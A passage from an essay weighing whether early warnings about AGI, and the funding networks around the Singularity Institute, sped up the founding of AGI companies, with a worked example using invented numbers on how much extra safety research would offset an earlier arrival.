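In 2012 Karnofsky feared a different harm, that research on Friendly AI would lead people to build agents rather than tools. The companies made little use of that research. The institute's circle instead gave them the belief that AGI was possible and enormously important, and introduced them to people who could fund it. Some ambitious people who are told that a machine could decide the future of the world will want to build it themselves.

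The usual answer is that somebody would have built it anyway. Computing was getting cheaper, and the neural networks that changed the field in 2012 came from university researchers whose work did not depend on the Singularity Institute. Google was already hiring such researchers before it bought DeepMind. On this view, the warnings brought AGI forward by a few years at most. Nobody can check this, but DeepMind's difficulty raising money from ordinary investors suggests that Thiel's early money made some difference to that company.

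Another reason is that the warnings affected who set out to build AGI. Tallinn argued in 2011 that the institute's work made it more likely that safety-conscious people would develop AGI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all employed safety researchers. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* describes how the hobby of a few transhumanists in the early 2000s grew into a respectable field with teams at leading companies and universities. However, each new company that meant to be more careful than the last also gave the others another rival to keep up with.

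An example with invented numbers shows how much extra safety research the defence requires. Suppose the total amount of safety research done so far doubles every two years. If AGI arrives a year early, the world loses the final year of work, about 29 per cent of the total it would otherwise have had (1 − 1/√2). To make up for this, the warnings must have increased the total by at least 41 per cent. They must have at least doubled it if AGI arrives two years early, and quadrupled it if AGI arrives four years early.

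Since almost nobody else was working on the problem in 2010, the warnings could well have doubled the amount of research. They are less likely to have quadrupled it, because some researchers would surely have started working on the problem once language models became powerful. The calculation also treats all research as equally useful. Early work on hypothetical machines probably taught people less than studying real ones did, so the year lost at the end is a bigger loss than the calculation suggests.

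The donors could not have funded warnings about AGI without also encouraging its development. Legg had learned about AGI from Yudkowsky and shared his worry about it, yet he co-founded a company to build it.
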